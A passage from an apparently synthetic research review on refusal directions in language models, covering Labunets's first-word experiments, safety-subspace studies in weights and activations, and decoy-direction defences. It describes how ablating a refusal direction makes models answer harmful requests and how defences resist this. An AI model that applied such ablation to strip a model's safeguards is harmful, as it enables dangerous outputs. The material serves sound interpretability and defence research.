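To link training more directly to the refusal direction, Labunets applied one tiny training step per prompt, recorded how the activation changed, and then restored the weights. Steps toward a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps toward either a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. This fits the first-word account, because training on any other opening makes "I" less likely. It also suggests the direction may partly represent the first word of the coming response instead of the decision to refuse.

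For 60 prompts, the activation changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the harmful activations after subtracting the harmless average. Labunets did not subtract each matrix's own average for this comparison, so a large average shared across prompts could account for most of the low rank. Ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French, are also low-rank.

The main axis of the activation changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56 at layer 7. By the $1-c^2$ rule, ablating an axis with that cosine would leave 69% of the component along the refusal direction. After centring, the remaining directions overlapped only partly. At layer 7, this overlap depended more on the prompt collection than on whether the training target was a refusal.

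### Do varied openings make ablation less effective?

Labunets first looked at this without any training, by choosing sets of 80 prompts whose refusals in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation worked less well on them. But the sets also contained different prompts, so more varied topics alone could have raised the rank. The openings of the model's own replies were also far less varied than those in the dataset.

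The fine-tuning experiment is better because it keeps the prompts fixed. Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, with each version using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings about equally often. Labunets tested each version once it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation reduced refusal less.

Labunets also followed two versions throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with sixteen, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions between two training runs. In both runs, the effect of ablation peaked and then faded as training continued, so it also depends on the amount of training.

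These results support the idea that varied openings make a single direction less effective, but only in one small model. Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to calculate it, so the results don't show how well it would work on new prompts. The mathematics covers supervised training on the first token, not later tokens, preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

The most important gap is that Labunets never tested removing several directions at once. Varied openings may spread refusal over a few directions that are just as easy to remove together. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

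The first-word account also doesn't easily explain the results for Qwen 3, which usually opens with "Okay" whether it refuses or answers. Removing one difference-in-means direction still made harmful answers far more common in the 1.7B model. Repeated wording later in the reply might have an effect similar to that of a repeated first word, but Labunets's calculations don't cover it.

Evidence from larger models suggests that the wording of refusals matters, but not that it changes their rank. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on the same requests with differently arranged refusals. The table shows how often two of the models answered XSTest questions that are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

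| Refusals used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence at the beginning | 39% | 49% |
| Stock sentence in the middle | 58% | 57% |
| Stock sentence at the end | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation without a stock sentence | 71% | 75% |

Each of these versions answered at most 4% of harmful AdvBench requests. On a second harmful set, the models trained only on explanations answered 6%, while those trained with the stock sentence first answered 2% or less. Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences make models rely more on superficial cues. If so, a direction learned from such data may partly track alarming words.

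### Do safety and general ability share a subspace?

Refusal training also appears low-rank in a model's weights, not only in its activations. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on refusals would change the weights of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 20 largest singular values of the change accounted for 86% to 95% of its total squared size.

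They also took a Llama 3 8B model that had been through harmful fine-tuning and trained it on a single refusal. Its harmful-answer rate fell from 95.5% to 0%, which suggests that training on one refusal changes the weights in much the same way as training on many does.

Some of this low rank is automatic. For one training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token, so a short example can't produce a high-rank gradient. The result also doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety.

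Several methods for protecting safety during further training assume that safety has a distinct subspace in the model's weights. *LoX* (2025), for example, defines this subspace by the leading singular directions of the weight change between a base model and its aligned version. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models.

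They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful replies. They then kept only the part of the new weight change $\Delta$ that lay in the candidate safety subspace, whose directions are the columns of $U_k$:

$$\Delta' = U_k U_k^\top \Delta.$$

A subspace specific to safety should preserve much of the increase in harmfulness but little of the improvement in mathematics. The researchers measured mathematics by accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by a model judge's scores from 1 to 5. The table converts their results into the share of each full change that remained when they kept half the directions. The controls used a random half of the same singular vectors.

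| Model | Mathematics gain kept: leading half | Mathematics gain kept: random half | Harmfulness increase kept: leading half | Harmfulness increase kept: random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

In every model, the leading directions preserved more of both changes than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions have a strong effect on whatever the model learns and aren't specific to safety.

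The results are still consistent with some specialization. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The exception, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained only seven percentage points in mathematics, so rounding strongly affects its shares.

Half of all the directions is also too many to count as a low-rank subspace. With only the leading 1% of directions, Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score was 1.81, barely above the aligned model's 1.74 and well below the fully fine-tuned model's 3.41. Harmful training therefore had most of its effect outside this small subspace.

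Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to filter out harm. They trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate safety subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones, but did not clearly reduce harmfulness any further. The weight tests gave similar results on a Llama model that they safety-trained with preference optimization.

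### The activation test

For activations, Ponkshe and colleagues used 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded the activation at the last generated token and found the leading principal directions for each set, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. They measured how far two of these subspaces overlap by

$$\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)},$$

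where the numerator adds up the squared cosines between the two sets of directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other.

Every pair of subspaces overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts, though they should if harmful prompts used a distinct subspace. The result was similar when the researchers used activations from earlier tokens or replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless ones from a refusal dataset.

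This shows that harmful and useful prompts share much of the model's activation space, but the test could easily miss a refusal direction. Two 50-dimensional subspaces that share 49 directions have an overlap of 98%, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. Two prompt sets can also vary along exactly the same directions while their averages lie far apart. Comparing only the directions of variation would miss that gap, which a difference in means would detect.

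### Why ablation can leave other abilities intact

Ponkshe and colleagues consider their findings compatible with refusal ablation, which shows that refusal in a given model is sensitive to a particular direction. They argue against the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety and remains separate from useful abilities during further training.

The two experiments also remove different things. Ablation removes one component of each activation, so the model can still do mathematics if its activations on mathematics prompts have little of that component, or if later layers don't use it to solve the problem.

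A weight change, in contrast, is a sum of terms $\sigma\,u v^\top$, each of which adds $\sigma(v\cdot x)u$ to a layer's output. Here $v$ determines which inputs have an effect, and $u$ is the direction in which the output changes. Ponkshe and colleagues restricted $u$ but not $v$. Training on mathematics and training on harmful replies could therefore change the output along the same directions in response to quite different inputs. This would appear as overlap in the weight test, even if ablating a refusal direction had little effect on mathematics.

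The separation isn't complete, since ablation also lowered TruthfulQA scores in the original single-direction study.

### Decoy directions

A model can also have a strong, low-rank difference between harmful and harmless prompts without refusal depending on it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) created such differences in *Decoy Direction Optimization* to defend against refusal ablation.

They edited a small number of MLP neurons to respond to the refusal direction and write along a decoy direction $u$ at right angles to it. If $a$ is the component along the refusal direction, each edited neuron adds

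$$s\,\beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)\,u,$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ set its strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result is small when $a$ is negative and grows roughly with $a^2$ when it is large and positive, so harmful prompts get a much larger decoy signal than harmless ones.

Suppose the two kinds of prompt differ by 3 units along the refusal direction before the edit, and the edit adds a difference of 30 units along the decoy. The difference in means becomes (3, 30), which has a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction. Ablating this estimated direction from an activation that contains the refusal signal but no decoy leaves 99% of the signal.

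But this geometry doesn't fully explain the protection. Ablating the difference-in-means direction makes the harmful and harmless averages equal at the layer where it was measured, which removes the average refusal difference along with the decoy. The defence must therefore also depend on variation between prompts or on other layers. For example, later layers might rebuild the refusal signal without as much of the decoy, and the estimated direction would then mostly miss it.

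The experiments also show that a perpendicular decoy isn't enough. The table gives harmful-answer rates for Llama-3-8B after standard ablation.

| Version of the model | Harmful-answer rate after ablation |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% |
| Random perpendicular decoys | 72.3% |
| Optimized decoys | 1.8% |

Muhamed and colleagues optimized the decoy directions by repeatedly simulating the ablation and adjusting them until the ablation changed the model's output as little as possible. They also penalized changes to refusals and to harmless answers. The final rates were below 10% in all six model families they tested. The defended Llama model answered 91.6% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, down from 94.8% originally, and its MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8.

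In the middle layers of three defended models, the estimated direction had a cosine near zero with the original refusal direction. Raising the number of prompts from 32 to 1,024 per class didn't solve the problem and left the harmful-answer rate between 6% and 12%. Attacks that adapt to the defence can still succeed on most harmful requests.

The defence shows how an ablation can fail even though refusal still depends on a low-dimensional signal. A decoy could give a high AUROC, a large first principal component and a low stable rank, yet removing it might leave refusal intact. That result alone would not show that refusal is spread over many directions.

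Another useful check would be to add the estimated direction to activations on harmless prompts, since a pure decoy shouldn't cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues' selection rule includes this check and would probably reject a pure decoy, but that wouldn't identify the direction refusal depends on. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces decoys this strong, although it could produce weaker signals that accompany refusal without causing it.
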